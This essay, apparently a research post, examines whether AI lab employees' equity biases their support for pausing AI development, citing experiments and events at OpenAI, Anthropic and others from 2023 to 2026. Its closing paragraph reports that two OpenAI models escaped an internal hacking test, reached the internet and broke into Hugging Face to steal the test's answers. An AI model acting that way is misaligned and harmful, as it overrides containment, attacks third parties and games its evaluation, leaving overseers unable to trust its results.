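When she put the risk at 10%, the employee had reason to support a three-month pause by her lab alone if the lab kept 93% of its value. Counting both her shares and her own life, she needed the pause to cut the risk by 1.0 percentage point, and it cut it by about 1.4. If owning shares has led her to put the risk at 7% instead, the same pause cuts it by slightly less than one point, so she opposes the pause. She could believe that either estimate was honest.

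### What each view predicts

The two arguments about equity lead to different predictions about lab staff. So does a third view, which is that equity matters little and that staff judge a pause by their beliefs about AI, their colleagues' opinions and their own careers.

| | Shares pay nothing after a catastrophe | Capital matters more after AGI | Equity matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a unilateral pause | Some, if it cuts the risk enough to make up for lost ground | Very little | Depends on beliefs, colleagues and career |
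| Support for a coordinated pause | Strong | Moderate, because the lab keeps its place | Depends on beliefs, colleagues and career |
| Large holders compared with small ones | More in favour of a pause that cuts the risk enough | More against a unilateral pause | No difference between people with similar beliefs and jobs |
| Change after selling | Less support if the fear is a survivable disaster; little change if it is extinction, which makes cash useless too | Less opposition to a unilateral pause | None |

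Support for a coordinated pause is weak evidence for any of these views, since all three allow for it. The last two rows are more useful but hard to test with a survey. Optimists tend to keep their shares, so large holders may oppose a pause because of what they already believed.

Comparing only people who give the same estimate of the risk can hide the effect of owning shares. If shares have lowered large holders' estimates from 10% to 7%, the comparison leaves out that change. It might show no difference between large and small holders even though equity had changed many people's minds.

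### Giving voters shares before an election

Researchers can get around this problem by giving people shares at random. Jha and Shayo did this before the Israeli election of March 2015 and reported the results in *Valuing Peace* (2019). Peace talks had tended to raise Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so shareholders had a financial reason to vote for parties that favoured talks. Their experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing whether owning shares makes people want to prevent a disaster.

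Researchers randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters, 309 to a control group that received nothing and 1,036 to groups that could receive assets worth about $50 or $100. Most of the assets tracked a share index, a bank or a telephone company, from either Israel or the Palestinian Authority. Some people instead received vouchers to buy assets. For up to seven weeks, people in the asset groups could trade a tenth of their holdings each week, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision.

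The researchers asked about politics in separate, anonymous surveys. When they asked the 840 people who accepted the offer what the study might be about, only one mentioned the election.

In Jha and Shayo's 2018 draft, 24.8% of the control group and 30.9% of the people assigned assets voted for parties that wanted to restart peace talks. For parties sceptical of talks, the shares were 35.8% and 31.2%. After adjusting for 2013 vote and many other characteristics, support among people assigned assets was 5.9 percentage points higher for the pro-talks parties and 4.4 points lower for the sceptical parties. If the assets had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as the first about 1% of the time and the second about 7% of the time, so the evidence for the pro-talks gain is stronger. These figures include the fifth of people assigned assets who never took them up. Among those who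 did, the estimated gain was 7.3 points.

At first sight, this supports the worthless-shares argument, because people who owned something voted to protect it. But several details suggest that the money itself had little to do with it:

- About a third of the people assigned assets had to give them up the weekend before the election, so the result could no longer affect their holdings. Their votes shifted at least as much as the others'.
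- People assigned $100 shifted only slightly more than people assigned $50, and the difference could easily be chance.
- People assigned assets became somewhat more likely to expect a peace agreement to help Israel's economy, but no more likely to expect it to help them personally.

Jha and Shayo conclude that following the market made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict. They found signs of the effect a year later. They call this part of their analysis exploratory because it relies on smaller groups. They think a larger stake might also influence votes directly.

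Most investors survive a war, so under the worthless-shares argument the shift should have weakened once people no longer owned the assets, but it didn't. Lab staff may also have less to learn from owning shares than these voters did. The effect tended to be larger among people who hadn't traded recently, and AI researchers already think about AI whether or not they own shares.

Among people in the experiment whose assets had lost value, those who had already given them up shifted clearly towards the pro-talks parties, while those still holding them hardly shifted. Earlier research had found that people become more cautious after a loss they can't undo, but take more risks while they can still hope to recover it. If lab staff react the same way, employees who are waiting to sell could become less cautious when the share price falls. This is tentative, because it depends on small groups in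 one experiment.

### Shares and views about fairness

Owning shares can also change opinions that have nothing to do with disasters. In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo (2021) gave people from a national sample in England substantial sums to invest over six weeks. An earlier draft (Margalit and Shayo, 2017) reports that 62% of participants had never invested in the stock market. Investing in shares moved participants to the right on redistribution, what people deserve, and how far success comes from merit or luck. They also became more willing to privatise national insurance, which funds British state pensions and some other benefits.

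In the Israeli experiment, participants' views on economic policy also moved slightly to the right, but the shift was small enough that it could be chance. They also became more willing to make concessions for peace, so owning shares doesn't make people more conservative or cautious about everything.

An employee whose shares have made her feel that success is deserved might be less willing to let a government interfere with her lab. She could then be less likely to support a coordinated pause if governments had to enforce it. Neither experiment tested attitudes toward this kind of restriction, so the connection is a guess.

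### Stock options and whistleblowing

Unlike these investors, lab staff own part of their employer and may learn about a problem there before anyone outside does. If they report it, the share price may fall.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied employees in a similar position. Using 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, they identified companies accused of publishing misleading accounts. They then looked at how many stock options each company gave its ordinary staff, meaning everyone except top executives. Posner (2016) sets out the main figures:

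| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of the company |
|---|---|
| Companies with no accusation | 1.62% |
| Accused companies, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| During it, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| During it, where no employee did | 2.44% |

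The last two rows evidently cover fewer cases, since both figures are below the 2.49% average. Companies without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than companies with one. Their staff also held more options in total, covering 6.14% of the company compared with 3.47%. Anthropic's staff hold about 15% of the company, including shares and stock units.

Call and colleagues think companies may use options to discourage staff from speaking up. In a press release reprinted as AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), Rajgopal went further, saying even a small increase in stock-based incentives could make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing. The study describes its evidence as "circumstantial" because the researchers couldn't observe why anyone spoke up or kept quiet.

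The data also cover only companies caught committing fraud, and only about 10% of them had a whistleblower, according to Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*. A company whose staff kept a fraud secret wouldn't appear in the data. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence "puzzling in several respects" and wants more research to rule out other explanations.

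The table shows that the accused companies were already granting more options than other companies before the alleged misreporting began, and that this earlier gap was about three-fifths the size of the later one. Perhaps fast-growing companies both grant more options and have accounting problems more often. That wouldn't explain why grants rose during the alleged misreporting and fell afterwards, so the options may still have had some effect.

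A later study points in the same direction. In *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), the accounting researchers Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western report that companies that gave ordinary staff more options did more to make their short-term results look better, for example by overproducing or offering customers overly generous credit. The link was stronger in companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price, and weaker in companies with more independent boards.

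Anthropic has few employees for a company of its value, so on this evidence the effect there could be strong. A more independent board might reduce it. This study shows only a correlation. The researchers also note that the extra effort staff make when they own options may be worth more to the company than the damage.

### When staff can sell

The effect of equity on whistleblowing may also depend on when people can sell. In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018), managers with unrestricted stock were less willing to blow the whistle than managers with restricted stock, which can't be sold for some time. A manager who can't sell has a reason to stop a fraud before it grows and does more damage to the share price.

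In a draft paper, *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson report an experiment with 211 people. They varied whether participants' stock options would vest soon or much later, and whether the share price was above or below the exercise price. Participants whose options would vest soon were more willing to report a fraud when the share price was above the exercise price. The reverse was true for those whose options would vest much later.

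Scheetz and colleagues found that self-interest partly explains the result for valuable options that are about to vest. Half of the employees who held options said they would sell their stock if they could when they discovered the fraud. Some apparently meant to protect their own money by selling before they reported the fraud, which would be illegal insider trading.

Most of the equity held by Anthropic's staff is still locked up, so they resemble the managers with restricted stock. If they think a hidden fault will damage the company before they can sell, they have a financial reason to raise it early. That reason gets weaker as more of their shares become available for sale, or if they expect the fault to stay hidden for years. These experiments measured what people said they would do about an imaginary fraud, which may differ a lot from what they would do about a real one.

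### Misreading the evidence

An employee who keeps quiet about a danger may know about it, but experiments on self-serving judgement suggest that she might instead have failed to recognise it.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of these experiments. Two people played opposite sides in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 over a road accident. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed how much a real judge had awarded. Each person received a $1 bonus for guessing within $5,000 of the true figure, which was $30,560 (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

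*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that people playing the motorcyclist guessed almost twice as much on average as people playing the driver. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much less likely to settle, even though failing to settle cost both of them money.

To test whether taking a side changed how people read the evidence, the researchers told some pairs their roles before they read the case and others only afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles beforehand settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a substantially smaller difference in the same direction. One of their statistical tests favoured the conclusion that there was no effect. They still consider the replication successful, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments in their own favour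 accounted for the whole difference in settlements. The bias is probably real but smaller than the original experiments suggested.

The timing of a financial stake could matter at labs too. An employee who formed her view of AI risk before joining, as many safety researchers did, may be less influenced by her shares than a colleague who first thought about the risk after receiving his. But both have to interpret new safety tests while owning equity.

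Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help. People who were warned about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In an experiment with 49 pairs of business students, Babcock and colleagues found that this exercise reduced the average gap between the two sides' guesses from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. A lab could ask staff to write down the best reasons for thinking a model is unsafe before they decide whether to release it.

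Professionals also favour the side they work for. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult accounting problems. Some auditors read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the imagined employer made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

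In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues had members of the public advise one side in the sale of a company. Afterwards, each adviser privately valued the company and could earn extra money for coming close to the judgement of impartial experts. Their valuations still favoured their own side. The advisers apparently believed these figures, since they had a financial reason to be accurate.

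Just imagining that they worked for the company influenced the auditors, even though they would have earned nothing more by approving the accounts. This gives some support to the view that equity matters little compared with colleagues and career. A lab employee with no shares might still read a safety test too favourably because she likes her colleagues and believes in the company.

### Which evidence applies to lab staff

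The Israeli experiment and the study of stock options could both be right, even though shareholders became more concerned about a danger in the first and kept quiet about one in the second. The Israeli investors' assets depended on the whole economy, and voting for peace did not lower their value. Staff at the accused companies had a stake in a single company, whose share price would probably have fallen as soon as they spoke up. The same person could therefore vote to protect her pension fund from a war and say nothing about false accounts at work.

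This partly reflects the difference between diversified and concentrated owners, but it also depends on what someone would lose by giving a warning. Some of the Israeli investors held shares in just one bank or telephone company, but they had no private information about it to withhold.

Lab staff are much more like the employees in the options study. The example employee has nearly all her wealth in one company, and a failed safety test or a unilateral pause could reduce that wealth within hours. A large stake doesn't guarantee that she will notice a danger, as bank executives' losses in 2008 showed. A coordinated pause is somewhat more like the vote for peace because it protects the whole economy and doesn't put her lab behind its rivals, though the delay may still lower the share price.

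The comparison with accounting fraud has limits. Fraud has to stay secret to work, but many lab staff talk openly about catastrophe. An AI catastrophe might also kill the people who kept quiet about it, whereas people who commit fraud aren't harmed if nobody discovers it. Shares are therefore more likely to affect what an employee thinks about a particular problem at her own lab than whether she accepts that AI is dangerous. She might sincerely tell a journalist that the chance of extinction is 10% and still find reasons to believe that her lab's next model is safe to release.

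The size of the effect is hard to predict. The example employee's stake is 100,000 times as large as the larger of the two stakes in Israel. That might make the effect much stronger, or she might already be rich enough not to care much about another million dollars.

Nobody has randomly varied how much equity lab staff own and then measured their views, but Anthropic's rapid growth may have produced something similar. Its valuation nearly tripled in a few months of 2026, before the IPO. If the company set new recruits' stock awards in dollars, people who joined just before the increase now own far more than people who joined just after it to do the same job. A researcher could compare what the two groups think about a pause. The difference in their wealth would come mostly from luck, so optimists' tendency to keep their shares would distort the comparison less.

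Some people in the field already expect equity to bias safety decisions. A 2024 proposal recommended paying risk evaluators, the staff who judge whether a model is safe, in cash, because almost everyone at a lab whose job is to sound the alarm would lose money by doing so. One person objected that colleagues might take a warning more seriously if it cost the evaluator money, but still thought cash was better on balance. The proposal did not measure the bias, so it is evidence only that people expect one. If evaluators behave like the auditors, paying them in cash would remove only part of the bias, because they would still work for the company whose models they judge.

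## How OpenAI and other lab staff acted from 2023 to 2025

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI's staff were in the middle of a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported the following Monday that the offer was due to end in early December, that the investors had not yet wired the money, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

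That Monday more than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman, according to Rachyl Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. They also demanded that the whole board resign, and said they might join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman got his job back late on Tuesday. The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (2023) reported that the sale would go ahead after all, for up to $1 billion of stock and perhaps more. It had gone through by February 2024, at a reported valuation of at least $80 billion.

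A law firm later reviewed Altman's dismissal and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that it resulted from a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. The board had not ordered a pause, so the episode is evidence of how staff react to a threat to their shares, but not of how they would react to a safety pause.

### What OpenAI's staff stood to lose

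If only current employees had sold, the $1 billion sale would have paid them about $1.3 million each on average. But the sale was a small part of what they could lose. In 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about what it would have cost to hire Altman, his leadership team and many of the staff on equivalent pay and equity. Microsoft estimated nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That is about 25 times the planned sale and 29% of OpenAI's valuation. The estimate includes salaries and hoped-for growth, so it overstates what the shares were worth that week, but most of the money at risk was clearly in equity that staff would have kept after the sale.

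People close to the events have cited the money as one factor. Helen Toner, one of the four board members who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a 2024 interview that some employees were "about to make a lot of money" from the sale. She also thought that people loved their teams, wanted to keep their jobs and were afraid of Altman. In the podcast *Artificial* (2024), the reporter Keach Hagey mentioned Altman's inspiring leadership and the excitement of building the product before mentioning the sale.

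Some of the staff were more candid. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), summarising interviews by Business Insider, reports that they had little wish to join Microsoft, partly because they expected to lose money by moving. This explains why the signers threatened to do something that would have wrecked the company whose shares they owned. The letter was a good way to protect those shares only if the board gave in.

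Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the biggest shareholders on its staff, helped cause the crisis by voting to dismiss Altman. By Monday he said he deeply regretted it. At the 2026 trial he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI's valuation had by then risen roughly tenfold since the dismissal, so his stake in 2023 was probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

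In sworn testimony from October 2025, recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a lawyer asked Sutskever whether, on the day after Sam Altman's dismissal, he had been worried about losing his equity. Sutskever answered that he "was not concerned" and said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. If so, he did not knowingly risk his fortune when he voted to dismiss Altman, because he didn't foresee the staff revolt that endangered it. Musk's lawyers tried to have him treated as a hostile witness because of his stake in OpenAI, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

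The other three directors who voted to dismiss Altman owned no OpenAI equity. When executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Sutskever disagreed, and most of the staff were appalled. The people without shares seemed more willing to let the company fail, but this is weak evidence that equity matters, because these directors also had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission and didn't work there every day.

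### Loyalty, distrust and pressure to sign

Loyalty to Altman was real, at least among senior people. Brockman and three leading researchers quit on the first day, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. They were giving up any unvested equity with no promise of replacement.

Many others had good reason to distrust the decision, regardless of what equity they held. According to the letter, the board had "never provided any written evidence" for its allegations. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had given Sutskever most of the screenshots he used in his case against Altman. Yet she testified that she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the board for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Courthouse News reports that Nadella couldn't get clear answers either, although Microsoft was OpenAI's largest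 investor.

Some of the later signers probably signed because of pressure from colleagues. Once nine in ten people had signed, those who had not were easy to notice, and Altman looked likely to return. Toner said people with bad experiences of him were afraid to object in case he came back. She also said staff had heard there were only two options, Altman's immediate return with a new board or the end of the company. The directors had discussed a third that weekend, a merger with Anthropic, which Sutskever opposed and which soon fell through.

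*An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a forum post, accepts that sentiment, self-interest and fear all played a part in the staff's support. It still treats that support as modest evidence that the board was wrong, and points out that Toner hasn't shown it to be worthless as evidence.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a position to every OpenAI employee. Marc Benioff of Salesforce was also trying to recruit them. The offers explain why staff risked little by threatening to leave, but not why they wanted Altman back.

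Over 90% of staff signed, which leaves too few non-signers to tell whether people with more to lose were more likely to sign. OpenAI had only about 375 employees in January 2023, so roughly half of the signers had been there less than a year and probably had little or nothing to sell in December. The tender offer can't explain their signatures, but they did have unvested equity, which would have been worthless if the company collapsed.

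The episode is modest evidence for the capital-matters-more argument and against the view that equity matters little, since staff with a valuable stake fought hard when it was in danger. It has little bearing on the worthless-shares argument, because the board never presented the dismissal as a way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who did not sign within 60 days could lose all their equity, including vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude people from tender offers, which would leave them with equity they couldn't sell.

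Kokotajlo refused because he wanted to be free to criticise the company. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, which he said was around 85% of his family's net worth. On those figures, the family had about $2 million and was prepared to be left with $300,000, a loss equivalent to halving its wealth between two and three times.

The news site Vox published the exit terms in May 2024. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI had told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity and had released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his stake. OpenAI later said current and former staff would have the same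 rights to sell in its tender offers.

Altman's account is still disputed. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). OpenAI did not respond directly to that allegation.

Kokotajlo's decision counts against the argument that capital will matter more after AGI. He expected AGI within a few years, yet he was willing to give up nearly all his capital just before he would, on that argument, need it most. The last staff share sale before he left valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and its reported valuation in November 2026 was $1.25 trillion. Even after allowing for new shares, the equity he was ready to lose might now be worth over $10 million.

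His beliefs did make the sacrifice smaller. He told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. If the shares would pay nothing in those cases, their expected value to him was about $510,000 at the 2024 price. This fits the worthless-shares argument's claim about what shares are worth, but it doesn't test the claim about a pause, because he was not giving up his equity in exchange for one.

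His choice was also unusual. Jacob Hilton, another researcher who cared about AI risk, had left OpenAI about a year earlier. He wrote in May 2024 that he had signed the same kind of agreement only to avoid losing his vested equity. He spoke out within weeks of OpenAI releasing him from the agreement, so the threat to his shares had apparently kept him quiet for a year. Hilton's case is stronger evidence that equity matters a lot than Kokotajlo's is that it matters little, because nobody knows how many others signed for Hilton's reason and never mentioned it.

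### Two staff letters in 2024

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, not to retaliate against critics by interfering with their vested equity, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. It also said staff should be free to go public if those routes failed, but it did not ask for a pause.

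| Signers | Current employees | Former employees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4, all anonymous | 7, of whom 2 anonymous |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 |

Kokotajlo and Hilton both signed. OpenAI had over a thousand employees by then, but only four current employees signed, compared with the 700 who had signed the letter supporting Altman seven months earlier. Staff who signed the earlier letter were siding with a popular boss and protecting the company's value, while those who signed this one accused AI companies of having strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

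Former employees generally still had equity, so they too would lose money if criticism hurt the company, but they no longer had a job, a manager or unvested equity there. Most of the signers from OpenAI had left the company, and no current OpenAI employee signed by name. This suggests that concern about careers and relations with colleagues kept more people quiet than the value of vested shares did, which somewhat supports the view that equity matters little. But critics also tend to leave, so current and former employees probably had different opinions to begin with.

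In the second letter, on September 9, 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI called on Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans and to keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them if their carelessness caused catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

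OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so their employees who signed were publicly disagreeing with their employers about a law that could reduce profits. Signing was much easier for Anthropic's staff because the company had concluded, after the bill was amended, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

The bill would have applied to every large developer doing business in California, so it was closer to a coordinated pause than a unilateral one, though it would have slowed the labs much less than either. All three views are consistent with some support for rules that apply to everyone, so the letter isn't strong evidence for any of them. Most of the labs' many thousands of employees did not sign it.

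### Backing a lawsuit against their own shares

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Markov, asked a federal court for permission to submit a brief supporting Musk's case against the company. They argued that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit mission by planning to restructure.

Markov told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. "A large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity," he said. The restructuring would remove the cap on returns, so anyone with OpenAI equity had a financial reason to want the restructuring to succeed.

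Markov had moved to Anthropic, a rival that would gain if OpenAI lost. He may have owned Anthropic shares, which could have offset some of his loss. Even so, someone trying only to protect his savings would have done better to keep quiet. His case counts against the capital-matters-more argument and suggests that beliefs can outweigh equity, at least for people who have already left. It is weak evidence about the worthless-shares argument, because the lawsuit was about who controlled and profited from OpenAI and would not have slowed development across the industry.

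### What staff wrote about their equity in 2025

In 2025, a new Anthropic recruit whose work would help shape Claude's character explained why he was accepting equity. He hoped to donate some of it, but he also wanted security, freedom in later career choices and money for his family. He acknowledged that the equity might distort his judgement. To limit this, he planned to keep his spending low enough that he would be comfortable if he left or his shares lost much of their value. He also did not rule out giving up the equity later.

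A critic replied that someone in such a job should first make sure he wouldn't lose a huge sum by concluding that a model was unsafe. The recruit agreed that the conflict was real and that an individual decision to leave the race could cost shareholders a great deal. But he said refusing equity wouldn't remove every financial pressure, because people who annoy their managers can also put their salaries at risk.

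A longer-serving Anthropic employee thought equity had very little effect on him. He said he had argued inside the company for commercially costly decisions, and wasn't sure he had ever thought about his shares while doing so. He believed his friends, his social circle and the status of his job biased him far more. Another person answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, as the experiments on lawsuits and auditors also found. The employee accepted that outsiders had no strong reason to take his word for it. His account supports the view that equity matters little, but he would have said the same if his shares had influenced him without his noticing.

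Pledging equity to charity doesn't necessarily make someone care less about the share price. According to one employee, Anthropic matches early staff's equity donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later recruits' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. Suppose the example employee joined early and pledged half of her $10 million in equity. With the match, charities would receive $20 million. If a pause cut the share price by 20% and the match fell in proportion, she would lose $1 million of her own and the charities would lose $4 million. If she cares as much about the charities as about herself, the pledge has made a pause much more costly to her.

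The same employee believed that many colleagues who had sold shares in earlier rounds had used the money to exercise more options, because this could greatly increase their eventual donations. For them, selling did not reduce their exposure to the company and may have increased it. One reader objected that being a rich philanthropist would be pointless if the world ended before the money was spent. This objection applies the worthless-shares argument to donations, and it is a reason both to give sooner and to support a pause.

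Some people saw an advantage in safety staff owning shares. An employee who tells colleagues that the company should stop, and that she would lose as much money as they would, may be more persuasive than someone with nothing to lose. This is less persuasive outside the company, because the public can't easily tell what is in a lab's interest and many people suspect that warnings about extinction are marketing.

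### Views on a moratorium

Lab staff also disagreed widely and publicly in 2025 about whether governments should stop the development of superintelligence. One OpenAI employee felt good about speeding up AI progress and opposed any general ban or pause. He thought it would deprive people of benefits and let computing power build up, allowing a sudden leap when the ban ended. But he supported banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Another OpenAI employee opposed a pause but defended a colleague who had called for one.

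A Google DeepMind researcher thought a global ban sounded nice in theory but had almost no chance politically. He expected that public statements would either go unnoticed or make safety researchers lose their influence inside the labs, and he would have been shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees made such statements. His opponent in the discussion replied that even a dozen respected people at one lab could make it easier for others to voice the idea.

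An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". He was about 70% confident that a global halt to progress in AI capabilities for a few decades would be a substantial improvement on what was happening. He would probably have preferred to slow progress by a factor of five to ten, with the option of stopping completely. He was much more pessimistic about a halt that let chips and algorithms keep improving.

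Even so, he thought his work was probably good on balance because he wanted Anthropic in particular to have more influence, though he saw the extra speed as a drawback. He would probably have quit if many people at other labs had felt as he did. He stayed because he doubted they would act on the same reasoning.

A shareholder considering how a pause would affect the value of their shares would probably take a similar position, supporting a pause if every lab stopped and otherwise wanting their own lab to keep up. His position fits the worthless-shares argument, which implies strong support for a coordinated pause. It also fits the capital-matters-more argument, since he opposed letting his own lab fall behind. But someone with no shares who trusted Anthropic more than its rivals could reach the same conclusion, so his position is also consistent with the view that equity matters little.

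The contrast with the DeepMind researcher is slightly more informative, because a DeepMind employee's shares depend much less on frontier AI than an Anthropic employee's do. If equity decided these opinions, and a halt would hurt shareholders, the DeepMind researcher should have found it easier to campaign for a halt. But he was the one who declined, citing political feasibility and his influence at work.

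## How staff judged slowing down in 2026

In 2025 a Google DeepMind researcher said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly backed a global ban on superintelligence. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", but they asked for much less than a ban. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Automated development here means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors.

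The signers wanted a way for all the labs to slow down together if that became necessary, and for outsiders to check that they had. They did not ask any lab to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan (2026), "They don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### Who signed

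On the code-sharing site GitHub, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the public list that evening, with each signer's employer and many job titles. Comparing it with the size of each company's staff gives a rough idea of how common signing was:

| Employer | Signers at launch | Staff | Signers as a part of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,300 | 10% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 to 8,000 | 4% to 7% |
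| Google | 191 | about 6,000 at Google DeepMind | at most about 3% |
| Meta | 62 | tens of thousands | about 0.1% |

Anthropic's staff number is from a published November count, and the other staff numbers are assumptions. Anthropic was growing quickly, so its true share for July is probably above 10%. Some of Google's signers work outside DeepMind, and most of Meta's staff don't work on frontier AI. More than 1,300 people had signed by September, which doesn't change these estimates much.

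The staff with the most concentrated stakes in frontier AI were the most likely to sign. Anthropic's employees signed more readily than Google's, whose shares get most of their value from other businesses. This is the opposite of what would happen if a valuable stake turned people against any kind of slowdown. But Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, and that could explain the whole difference.

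Job titles are a rough guide to holdings, since senior people tend to have joined early and received larger grants. At least four of Anthropic's seven founders signed, including Dario Amodei, compared with about a tenth of the staff. Each founder's stake was worth about $19.9 billion at the IPO price four months later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. Ilya Sutskever signed too, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. He had left OpenAI but had valued his stake there at about $7 billion.

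So shareholders with very large stakes were willing to support a coordinated slowdown in principle, but founders this rich are a poor guide to what someone with $10 million would do.

Some signers are among the people whose jobs, status and unvested equity a pause in training would put most at risk. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains Anthropic's base models, wrote that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down. One of his counterparts at OpenAI said he was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

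Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who both now work at the AI company Thinking Machines, also signed. They wrote The Intelligence Curse, essays about how AI could leave power with the owners of capital. Drago commented that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI, and that a mechanism invented in a crisis was more likely to be a bad one. Evidently someone can believe that capital will matter more after AGI and still want the labs to be able to slow down together.

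### What signing cost

Signing the statement was easier than earlier dissent because Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it, so most of the signers were agreeing with their employers. About three-quarters of the signers gave their names. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter on the right to warn, which criticised the labs, stayed anonymous, although they owned shares in a company then worth far less. This suggests that an employer's approval affects whether people speak publicly at least as much as the size of their stake does.

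Seventy signers also left comments, many of them saying that no lab could slow down alone. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote one Anthropic engineer. An Anthropic manager thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". This isn't quite right for a shareholder, because delay itself has a cost.

Beyond that, the signers disagreed widely. An OpenAI researcher who prepares for misaligned models thought the world might urgently want an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. A Google researcher thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. An Anthropic engineer didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. An OpenAI employee wanted the United States to keep its lead. The wording was loose enough for all of them to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would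 accept an actual pause.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals. In July it disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test of their hacking skills. According to Nolan, they used a previously unknown flaw to get onto the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its models.

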